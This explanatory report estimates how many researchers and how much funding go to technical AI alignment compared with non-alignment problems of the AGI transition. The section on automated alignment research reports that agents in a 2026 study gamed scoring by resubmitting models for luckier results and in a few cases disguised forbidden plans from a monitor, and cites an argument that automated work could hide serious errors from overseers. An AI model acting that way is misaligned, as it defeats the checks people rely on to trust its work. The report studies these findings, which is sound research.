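# How neglected are the non-alignment problems of the transition to AGI? Funding and researchers compared

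## What neglectedness means and which problems are compared

The transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the period in which AI comes to match, and then exceed, human ability at most intellectual work. Much of the concern about it has focused on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend. Some researchers think the transition would bring several other problems of similar importance. AI systems might turn out to deserve moral consideration, a small group might use obedient AI to seize a country, and nobody has settled who may own asteroids or other star systems. This report calls these non-alignment problems because they could all go badly even if AI systems did exactly what their designers wanted.

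The same researchers often add that hardly anyone works on these problems, and that they are far more neglected than alignment. A problem is neglected in this sense if it gets few people and little money compared with other problems. One can therefore test the claim by counting both, although this is harder than it sounds.

### The grand challenges

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes this case at length. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that by the time AI research effort rivals human research effort, it could be growing by 25 times a year or more, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Total research effort would then rise sharply, and they think a century's worth of technological progress could follow in under ten years. They give such an intelligence explosion a better than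 even chance of happening by 2100, and think it could well start by the mid-2030s.

They wrote against what they call the "all or nothing" view, on which everything hangs on alignment. If alignment fails, humanity loses control for good. If it succeeds, aligned superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) sorts out the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the explosion would force many other decisions on people, quickly, and that some of them would be hard to reverse. They call these grand challenges and give the term an exact meaning in a footnote. Take the difference in value between painless human extinction tomorrow and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if the way people handle it shifts the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of that difference. The bar is fairly low,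 and a long list follows from it:

- AI takeover: AI systems with goals at odds with human interests could outwit the people overseeing them and disempower humanity.
- Highly destructive technologies: faster research could bring engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals, and could also make states more likely to use them.
- Power-concentrating mechanisms: a ruler with an automated army and civil service no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, so nearly all power could end up with one country, one company or one person.
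- Value lock-in mechanisms: surveillance, permanently loyal AI staff and unbreakable commitments could let a regime fix its values in place for a very long time.
- AI agents and digital minds: societies will have to decide who answers for what AI agents do, and whether some AI systems have welfare or rights of their own.
- Space governance: whoever gets there first could claim the resources of the Solar System, and later other stars, before there are rules that others accept.
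- New competitive pressures: rivalry could reward the most reckless actors, make blackmail easier, and push people to hand one function of society after another to AI.
- Epistemic disruption: AI persuasion could damage people's ability to reason together, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive.
- Abundance: the gains in wealth could be enormous, and the difficulty lies in capturing and sharing them.
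- Unknown unknowns: most of the relevant technologies may be ones that nobody has imagined yet.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that "the broader sweep of grand challenges looks alarmingly neglected." The sentence has no footnote, and the paper's discussion of the ten challenges doesn't support it with a count of people or money. The closest it comes to a budget is under epistemic disruption, where it mentions perhaps ten billion dollars a year of spending on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, but that spending contributes to the problem. On neglect itself, the paper offers a few impressions: "almost nobody" has tried to think through legal protections for digital people, "very little thought" has gone into rules for AI agents, and settlement beyond the Solar System is not currently a major topic in space law.

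These impressions deserve some weight, since the two work on the subject and would probably know if a large field existed, but they can't be used to calculate a ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think alignment has too few people. They describe the risk of AI takeover as getting more attention but still "much more neglected than it should be". MacAskill made the comparison with alignment more explicit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. He described his research agenda as a search for challenges that are currently neglected but roughly comparable in importance to AI takeover or engineered pandemics.

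### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Neglectedness matters only together with a problem's scale and solvability. The usual way of combining the three comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, defines them precisely. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that would be solved if the resources going to it doubled. Neglectedness depends on how many resources the problem already gets. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, others call scale "importance" and solvability "tractability". This report uses "tractability" from here on.

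Suppose a volunteer has one Saturday and can join a litter clean-up either on the town beach or along the canal. Scale is how much the town would gain from having the place clean. Tractability is how much more of the litter would be cleared if the crew doubled. Neglectedness is how few people have already turned up. If there are two hundred volunteers on the beach and three at the canal, the beach crew will have picked up the bottles and cans by mid-morning and the next arrival will be looking for cigarette ends, while bottles will still be lying along the canal. So the canal is probably the better choice, unless hardly anyone walks along it, or most of the rubbish is underwater and nobody has brought a net.

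Crowding matters because people take the best opportunities first, so each additional person tends to achieve less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* multiplies the three factors to estimate roughly how much good one more person or dollar would do.

Of the three factors, neglectedness is the one people try to measure, mostly because they can. Judgements of scale depend heavily on values, such as how much weight someone gives to future generations or to animals. 80,000 Hours considers tractability typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, whereas staff and budgets already exist and can be counted. Differences in neglectedness can also be very large. 80,000 Hours gives the example of global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives under $100 million. If gaps of that size separated alignment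 from the non-alignment problems, even a rough count would be enough to show them. Smaller gaps would be less conclusive. In 80,000 Hours' overall scores, two points represent a factor of ten, and it regards a difference of three points or fewer between two problems, about thirtyfold, as closer to a tie.

A low count also doesn't show by itself that more people should work on a problem, because others may have good reasons to stay away. On the "all or nothing" view, for example, people may be right to leave these problems until aligned superintelligence can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some cases. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both would probably arrive late. They reject it where a challenge comes before the help does, as a power grab using moderately capable AI might. They also reject it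 where the chance to act closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and rivals will agree to share power more readily while none of them knows who will win. A third exception is work that brings useful AI advice forward or widens access to it. The case for more work therefore has to be made problem by problem.

### The units

Counts of researchers and funding use five measures. Head count is the number of people who work on a problem, however much time they spend on it. Full-time equivalent (FTE) measures their total working time, so one person working full time or two working half time make one FTE. Yearly spending is what organisations pay out in a year. Grants made are the awards a funder signs in a given period, and funds committed are the total it has promised, including money it has not yet awarded.

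A hypothetical institute studies how falsehoods spread during elections. Its website lists twelve people: four full-time researchers, four academics who each work there half-time, two full-time office staff and two unpaid advisers who occasionally attend meetings. In 2025 a foundation pledges the institute $10 million over five years and signs a first grant of $4 million. Hiring is slow, and the institute spends $1.2 million by December.

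| Measure | Figure for 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Head count, from the website | 12 people |
| FTE, everyone on the payroll | 8 |
| FTE, researchers only | 6 |
| Yearly spending | $1.2 million |
| Grants made | $4 million |
| Funds committed | $10 million |

All of these figures are correct, yet the largest head count is twice the smallest FTE figure, and the largest funding figure is eight times the smallest. If the foundation signs no new grant in 2026, a list of that year's grants will show nothing for the institute, even though all its staff are still working and spending the first award. Adding the foundation's grants to the institute's spending would count the same dollars twice.

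Whether to measure current or cumulative spending depends partly on the problem. A footnote in 80,000 Hours' career guide contrasts malaria nets, which last about two years, with a malaria vaccine, which researchers need to invent only once. Current spending matters for nets, while total spending over the history of the research matters for the vaccine. Much work on the AGI transition is more like the vaccine, since an argument about the moral status of AI doesn't need replacing every two years, but yearly figures are usually easier to find. To compare people with money, 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats ten full-time staff as equivalent to $1 million a year, or $100,000 each. This is only a rough conversion (the invented institute spends $150,000 per FTE). Where staff and funding figures disagree, 80,000 Hours uses whichever shows more resources. It also assumes that any problem receives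 at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, because small efforts are easy to miss.

### Narrow and broad counts

Deciding which work to count is harder than choosing the units. Suppose the institute spends half its research time on AI systems that can out-argue voters and half on ordinary rumours. Someone counting the people preparing for AI-driven damage to public reasoning could report three FTE or six, depending on whether they include the work on rumours. A broader count could also include fact-checkers, journalists and media scholars, all of whom help keep public debate honest.

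A narrow count includes only people or money aimed at a problem in the form it takes in the transition to AGI. For money, this usually means dedicated funding, whose stated purpose is to address that problem. A broad count includes everyone, or all the money, in the established fields relevant to the problem. For space, a narrow count might include only the few people asking who should control other star systems, while a broad one would include every space lawyer. For concentration of power, a broad count would include competition lawyers and scholars of coups.

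80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes direct from indirect effort, using ageing as its example. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing as such, but a great deal of biomedical research helps, and most of the progress on ageing probably comes from it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, then accounts for indirect effort under tractability. If most of the useful work is happening elsewhere, doubling the small dedicated group will not add much progress, because others have already tried many of the promising approaches. This method is consistent, but it only works if the narrow count is paired with a tractability estimate that reflects the indirect work. For example, combining a tiny narrow figure for public reasoning with ordinary tractability ignores the work of fact-checkers.

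This report compares technical alignment with eight non-alignment problems: the moral status and welfare of digital minds, AI-enabled concentration of power, the governance of space, epistemic disruption, gradual disempowerment, value lock-in, extreme suffering and AI misuse. Well-behaved AI would not by itself solve any of the eight. Most come from the list of grand challenges. Gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over influence step by step to more competent AI systems until they have little left, appears there under competitive pressures. AI misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, overlaps with destructive technologies. Extreme suffering has no heading in the list, but a footnote on blackmail mentions the possibility of extortionists creating digital beings to torment them.

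This comparison leaves out abundance and the unknown unknowns. Most of the world economy is in some sense working on abundance, and nobody can staff a project on a problem that hasn't been identified. The comparison includes AI takeover as the problem that alignment research is meant to prevent. Alignment researchers can also be counted narrowly or broadly. Most head counts cover technical AI safety, which adds evaluations, AI security and other technical work to alignment proper. People in AI governance, who work on laws and institutions for AI, don't fit neatly on either side of the comparison because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, their field has never dealt only with misalignment.

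## How many people work on technical alignment

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy), up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. These figures cover AI safety as a whole, so the number working on alignment has to be worked out from his lists.

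### The count of September 2025

McAleese compiled a list of organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, with further data from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. For each organisation he recorded the founding year, a research category and an estimated number of FTEs. He based each estimate on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with it, and called the result "an intuitive guess based on this information." His total is the sum of these estimates.

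The technical column adds up to 629 FTEs. Three of the organisations closed or stopped technical work in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (10 FTEs), the Future of Humanity Institute (10) and a research group at New York University (5). Without them, the total is 604. McAleese mentions 70 technical organisations in his text, but his table has 69 rows, and the total printed beneath it, 645, is left over from a version that listed the research organisation Apart Research twice. He also gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs in the text, but 45 with 489 FTEs in the table. These differences matter little because every entry is a guess.

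The growth rate is less certain. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, which would double the field in a little under four years. He didn't have the organisations' sizes in past years, so he assumed that each had always been as large as it was in 2025. He therefore counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year the company was founded. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on extreme risks from AI then, compared with about 50 on McAleese's curve. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

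Going from the 300 FTEs he estimated in 2022 to 604 in 2025 would mean growth of 26% a year, but the later list includes organisations that the earlier one lacked. The organisations in the new table that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, which would mean growth of only 16% a year. That figure is too low because it counts those organisations at their 2025 sizes. So 21% is a reasonable middle figure. Another commenter estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, in which case safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

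### From AI safety to alignment

McAleese gives each technical organisation one category. Adding up his active organisations by category gives the following.

| Category | FTEs |
| --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous technical safety research | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
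| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI forecasting | 5 |
| Lock-in risk | 2 |
| Nine smaller categories, including AI control and agent foundations | 53 |
| All active organisations | 604 |

Four of these categories fall outside alignment. Evaluators measure a model's behaviour without necessarily changing it, security researchers mostly defend systems against attackers, and forecasters predict how fast AI will improve. The two people in the lock-in category work on one of the non-alignment problems. Subtracting these four categories, which total 128 FTEs, leaves about 476.

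This figure could be too low or too high. Each organisation gets a single label, so the count leaves out anyone doing alignment research inside an evaluations group, and some evaluations test for the deception that alignment researchers worry about. However, the miscellaneous row covers a lot besides alignment. It includes scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves), which clearly belongs, but also work on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), much of which is meant to stop people misusing AI. Another 60 FTEs in the row belong to MATS, Apart Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety, and much of these organisations' work is training or hosting newer researchers. A strict count of alignment researchers could be well below 400.

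The alignment figure excludes the 500 non-technical FTEs, although how they are divided between alignment and the other problems can change the comparison considerably.

### Is 604 too low?

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below his later estimate. This is fairly accurate for a three-year forecast, but it is weak evidence that the count is right, because he made both estimates in much the same way. If one omits a whole type of researcher, the other probably does too.

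McAleese's list covers people at organisations that do recognisable AI safety work, so it omits university researchers who study alignment but call it something else. Commenters also pointed to Chinese institutes that he had left out. The counts for the organisations he did list may be too low. He gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, 10 full-time equivalents, but one of its researchers put the number of technical staff at about 18. The list also excludes people who divide their time between safety and other AI research, even though several of them could add up to one full-time researcher.

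One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, so that 2016 now had more than 100 technical researchers instead of the fewer than 50 in the earlier post. Perhaps each new count includes people who had been working on the subject for years but hadn't been listed. If so, the 2025 count is probably missing people too. The commenter inferred an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the true number of people working on technical AI safety between about 900 and 1,200.

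The inference is weaker than it looks, because much of the revision comes from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Under that rule, a group founded in 2015 with ten people in 2025 would have had two in 2016. The new rule gives it ten from the start, which raises the counts for early years even if no new researchers were found. The counts for 2022 are a better test, because he was then estimating current staff. His figure was 300 and the new table implies 386, which is 29% more. Part of that increase also comes from giving organisations their later sizes, so the organisations he missed in 2022 and later found account for an undercount of less than 30%. This test can't detect people whom both counts missed, and most of them could well be at the AI companies.

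### Safety staff at the AI companies

McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These 85 are about a seventh of the technical total, though the three companies employ thousands of people. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judging partly by their published research. He accepted that many other staff might work on safety some of the time, which could significantly raise the effective number.

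An earlier report gives some support to his OpenAI figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety were left. This is one former employee's recollection, and it covers a narrow group of specialists.

In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reported an independent count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give Parmy Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count the staff. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full-time on safety, a little over 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

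Glass.ai counted 119 people for Anthropic, about three times McAleese's 40. Some of the difference may be growth over six months, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's deliberately broad definition. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. It also covered work on keeping AI products secure and on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. Much of this work is useful, but it isn't alignment research.

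Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the three gave its own figure. Their obvious interest in looking careful is a reason to discount the complaint somewhat, but safety work at an AI company isn't confined to one department. An engineer who trains a chatbot both to refuse dangerous requests and to write better may or may not be counted as safety staff.

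Replacing the 85 FTEs that McAleese gives the three companies with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total for technical AI safety from 604 to 892. This mixes two definitions and two dates, and it adds xAI, which McAleese doesn't list. But the 48% increase is close to the lower end of the commenter's guess. The figure for technical AI safety in late 2025 was therefore probably between 600 and 1,200, depending mostly on how many people inside the companies one counts. The same uncertainty applies to alignment alone, where the figure may be several hundred, perhaps as many as 1,000.

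No comparable count of the whole field appears to have come out in 2026. Extending McAleese's 604 by one more year at 21% gives about 730 FTEs in technical AI safety for the autumn of 2026, and extending the 476 gives about 575 in alignment. The growth rate behind both estimates is uncertain, and hiring may have sped up. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a Korean newspaper report from October 2026, cites LinkedIn data showing that demand for AI safety staff rose by 91% in a year. LinkedIn's category includes policy jobs and people who build safeguards into products. Demand can also rise this much while the workforce grows far more slowly. If vacancies in a field of 600 people rose from 60 to 115 and were all filled, the field would grow by less than a fifth.

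### Research done by AI agents

All of these figures count only people, but AI now does some of the research. FTEs are a useful measure of effort as long as one person gets roughly the same amount of work done in a year on different teams. Suppose two alignment teams each have five full-time researchers, and one team also has fifty AI agents running experiments every night. Both teams count as five FTEs, but the one with the agents may be doing far more work.

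An August 2026 study by Anthropic researchers gives an idea of how large this effect could become. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built "automated alignment researchers" from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents had to find a way to train a small, openly available language model to behave better.

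Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.

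For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% on a test of honesty has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The program combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one. Methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions didn't count. One more benchmark was hidden from the agents throughout.

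For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also did better in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best, so luck also inflates their score. For three of the seven failures, no human idea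 both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the best human idea was easy to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest either.

A second test is more relevant to a head count. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion did not measurably help the agents on these tasks.

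The agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's daily pay. That excludes the graphics processors, the literature survey and the salaries of the people who built the system. Funding totals would reflect some of the agents' work, because someone has to pay for the computing, but a headcount would miss all of it.

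In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65% using only about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. But the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures in the study.

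Converting these hours to FTEs and adding them to the human total would be a mistake. The agents could make progress because people had already defined deception and sycophancy and built tests for them. Some of the hardest alignment problems, such as how to supervise a system that understands a subject better than its supervisors do, have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that alignment research involves many vague tasks whose results are difficult to check. More automated research could make things worse if agents doing these tasks produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because developers would then believe that a system was aligned when it wasn't.

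Chen and colleagues found some dishonesty even on easily scored tasks. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method, but a person still had to design the safeguards, and a head count includes that labour.

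The number of human researchers is therefore probably becoming a worse measure of effort on the parts of alignment that can be scored, while remaining a fairly good one for the other parts and for the non-alignment problems. Agents can write about who should own an asteroid or whether a chatbot can suffer, but they have no benchmark for judging whether a new answer is better than the last. Unless that changes, automation will add more effort to the measurable part of alignment than to any of these problems, and comparing head counts alone will understate how much more work alignment gets.

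## How much money goes to technical alignment

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. In 2026 a single foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders that McAleese updated in January 2025, gathers the earlier estimates. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from the effective altruism movement, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. McAleese's own figures for 2023 add up to roughly $125 million. The largest amounts were $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from AI companies and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

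He counted only work on risks from advanced AI, so he left out research on privacy or fairness. But he included policy work, so his totals, like most newer ones, cover much more than alignment. The newer figures are also hard to add up because some funders report what they have promised and others report what they have paid.

### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grants reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

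These are commitments, and many of the grants last for years, so spending in 2026 will be well below $1 billion. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. The largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

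The commitments cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting researchers. Alignment may be a small part of this. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automatically compiled site, cites an analysis of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had on record for 2024, which found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for everything else. This evidence is second-hand, out of date and covers only a sixth of the $168 million, so it's a poor guide to the whole portfolio. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's post names the amounts of four grants, and three of them are for alignment or closely related work. Those three make up 78% of the roughly $308 million total, and one of them is $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation presumably chose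 these examples because it was proud of them, so they may not be typical either.

The most useful source on other funders is *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled for people seeking grants. Many of its figures are guesses from public information. The table uses funders' own figures for Coefficient Giving and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and the bulletin's figures for the rest.

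| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Money directed to grantees; 2026 is the first half doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Grants; 2026 is a guess |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Grants; 2026 is a plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | $30M | Recommended grants; 2026 is the middle of a planned range |
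| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Grant programmes; 2026 is a guess |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The $350 million estimate for 2026 is double the increase in a running total on its website between January and June, so it would be too high if those months included one very large grant. Neither Longview's total nor Macroscopic's is mainly alignment money. Longview also runs a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

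The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is easier to check because it publishes a list of grants. It gives away money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, using a panel of evaluators who estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2024 total at $19.86 million. The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere.

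SFF's 2025 grants include $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity group, and $30,000 for a group planning how to feed people after a disaster. Judging by the names and stated purposes, between $5 million and $8 million went to technical AI safety. The lower figure covers groups that mainly do alignment research or train people for it, such as FAR.AI, and the higher one adds evaluators such as METR. So only about a sixth of this AI safety funder's money went to alignment. For 2026, *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates $10 million to $20 million for the main track. SFF is also running separate rounds on subjects such as climate change.

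Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund have narrower roles. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, made 27 grants for academic AI safety research through its $10 million programme. The Long-Term Future Fund gives mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. In McAleese's data, its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimates that the fund spent $4.3 million on AI safety in 2023. The bulletin puts its more recent spending at about $3 million, although the fund hasn't published a payout report for a long time.

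The OpenAI Foundation could soon outgrow all of these. The non-profit owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. It has since promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", with no public timetable. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

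AI resilience is one of those programmes, and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he didn't say how much each area would get. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, and alignment would get less because some of that would pay for independent testing. The bulletin's $250 million for 2026 is a guess based on Zaremba's figure and covers more than alignment.

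Far more money may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That figure covers all causes and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, so none of it belongs in a total for 2026. Grant-makers are already struggling to keep up. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that for each grant-maker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

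### Governments

The clearest example of a public alignment programme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to a February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it has more than £27 million for research and has chosen 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due to open that summer. The £27 million is the total fund, which researchers will probably spend over more than one year.

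Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences as backers, alongside public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The project's total funding is therefore a poor measure of government spending on alignment.

The institute also pays for its own staff and computing. In 2023 the UK government announced a one-off commitment of £100 million for the taskforce that later became the institute. Much of the institute's work is testing models, which falls outside alignment. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

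Other public money reaches alignment through ordinary university budgets, where it is very hard to identify. A government may pay for a doctorate on why neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations, and the student may never use the word "alignment". McAleese's best guess for academic money from outside the usual AI safety funders was $1 million a year, but his model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related research he included.

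### AI companies

AI companies do disclose some of their gifts to outside researchers. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, is the £5.6 million above in dollars. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for research on subjects such as interpretability and supervising AI. The companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, has an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Several projects in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* test whether AI could help with cyberattacks, which concerns misuse more than alignment.

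Alignment work inside the AI companies almost certainly costs more. Zaremba writes that they are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no figure. Estimating one would be hard because the same work often makes a product both safer and better. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This alignment technique also turns a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for. An accountant could defensibly count the raters' wages as research, product development or safety.

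The problem remains when outsiders do the work. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, examine its models during training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the purposes are debugging and alignment, and the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire finds out why a model keeps giving up on long tasks, OpenAI can improve its product and perhaps better understand the model's goals.

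Without accounts, safety spending can be estimated by multiplying the number of safety staff by the cost of each. McAleese did this for four companies, using 2023 team sizes. Tax returns showed that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood, so he assumed that a researcher costs an organisation about twice their salary. The teams had between 5 and 40 people, and he estimated that the four companies together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

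Updating the estimate mostly means choosing new staff numbers. With his 2025 counts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in that order, and his old costs per person, the total is:

(40 × $600,000) + (15 × $600,000) + (30 × $400,000) = $45 million a year

This estimate is low because it assumes that costs haven't risen since his model and that nobody outside these teams does alignment work. A higher estimate starts from Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies. I assume that half of them work on alignment, which is a guess because Glass.ai defined safety staff so broadly. I also assume that each earns $360,000, McAleese's median for Anthropic. At Redwood's ratio of 3.3 times salary, each would cost about $1.2 million, for a total of about $220 million.

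Even $220 million could be too low if alignment teams use a lot of computing. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing and used 1% of that for alignment experiments would add $100 million to the total. Redwood's ratio includes some computing, but a non-profit can't run experiments as large as those of a company that trains the largest models.

### Counting a grant twice

Adding up these sources can double-count money, because some organisations regrant what they receive. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund made $6.67 million in grants. Adding both gives $9.77 million, but only $6.67 million reached researchers and other final recipients, assuming the fund passed on the whole gift that year. McAleese avoids this problem by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from the total.

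OpenAI's $7.5 million can be counted four times. OpenAI gives it, Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, the Alignment Project includes it in its £27 million, and the universities that receive it eventually report their shares as research income. Adding up all four sets of accounts would give a total of $30 million.

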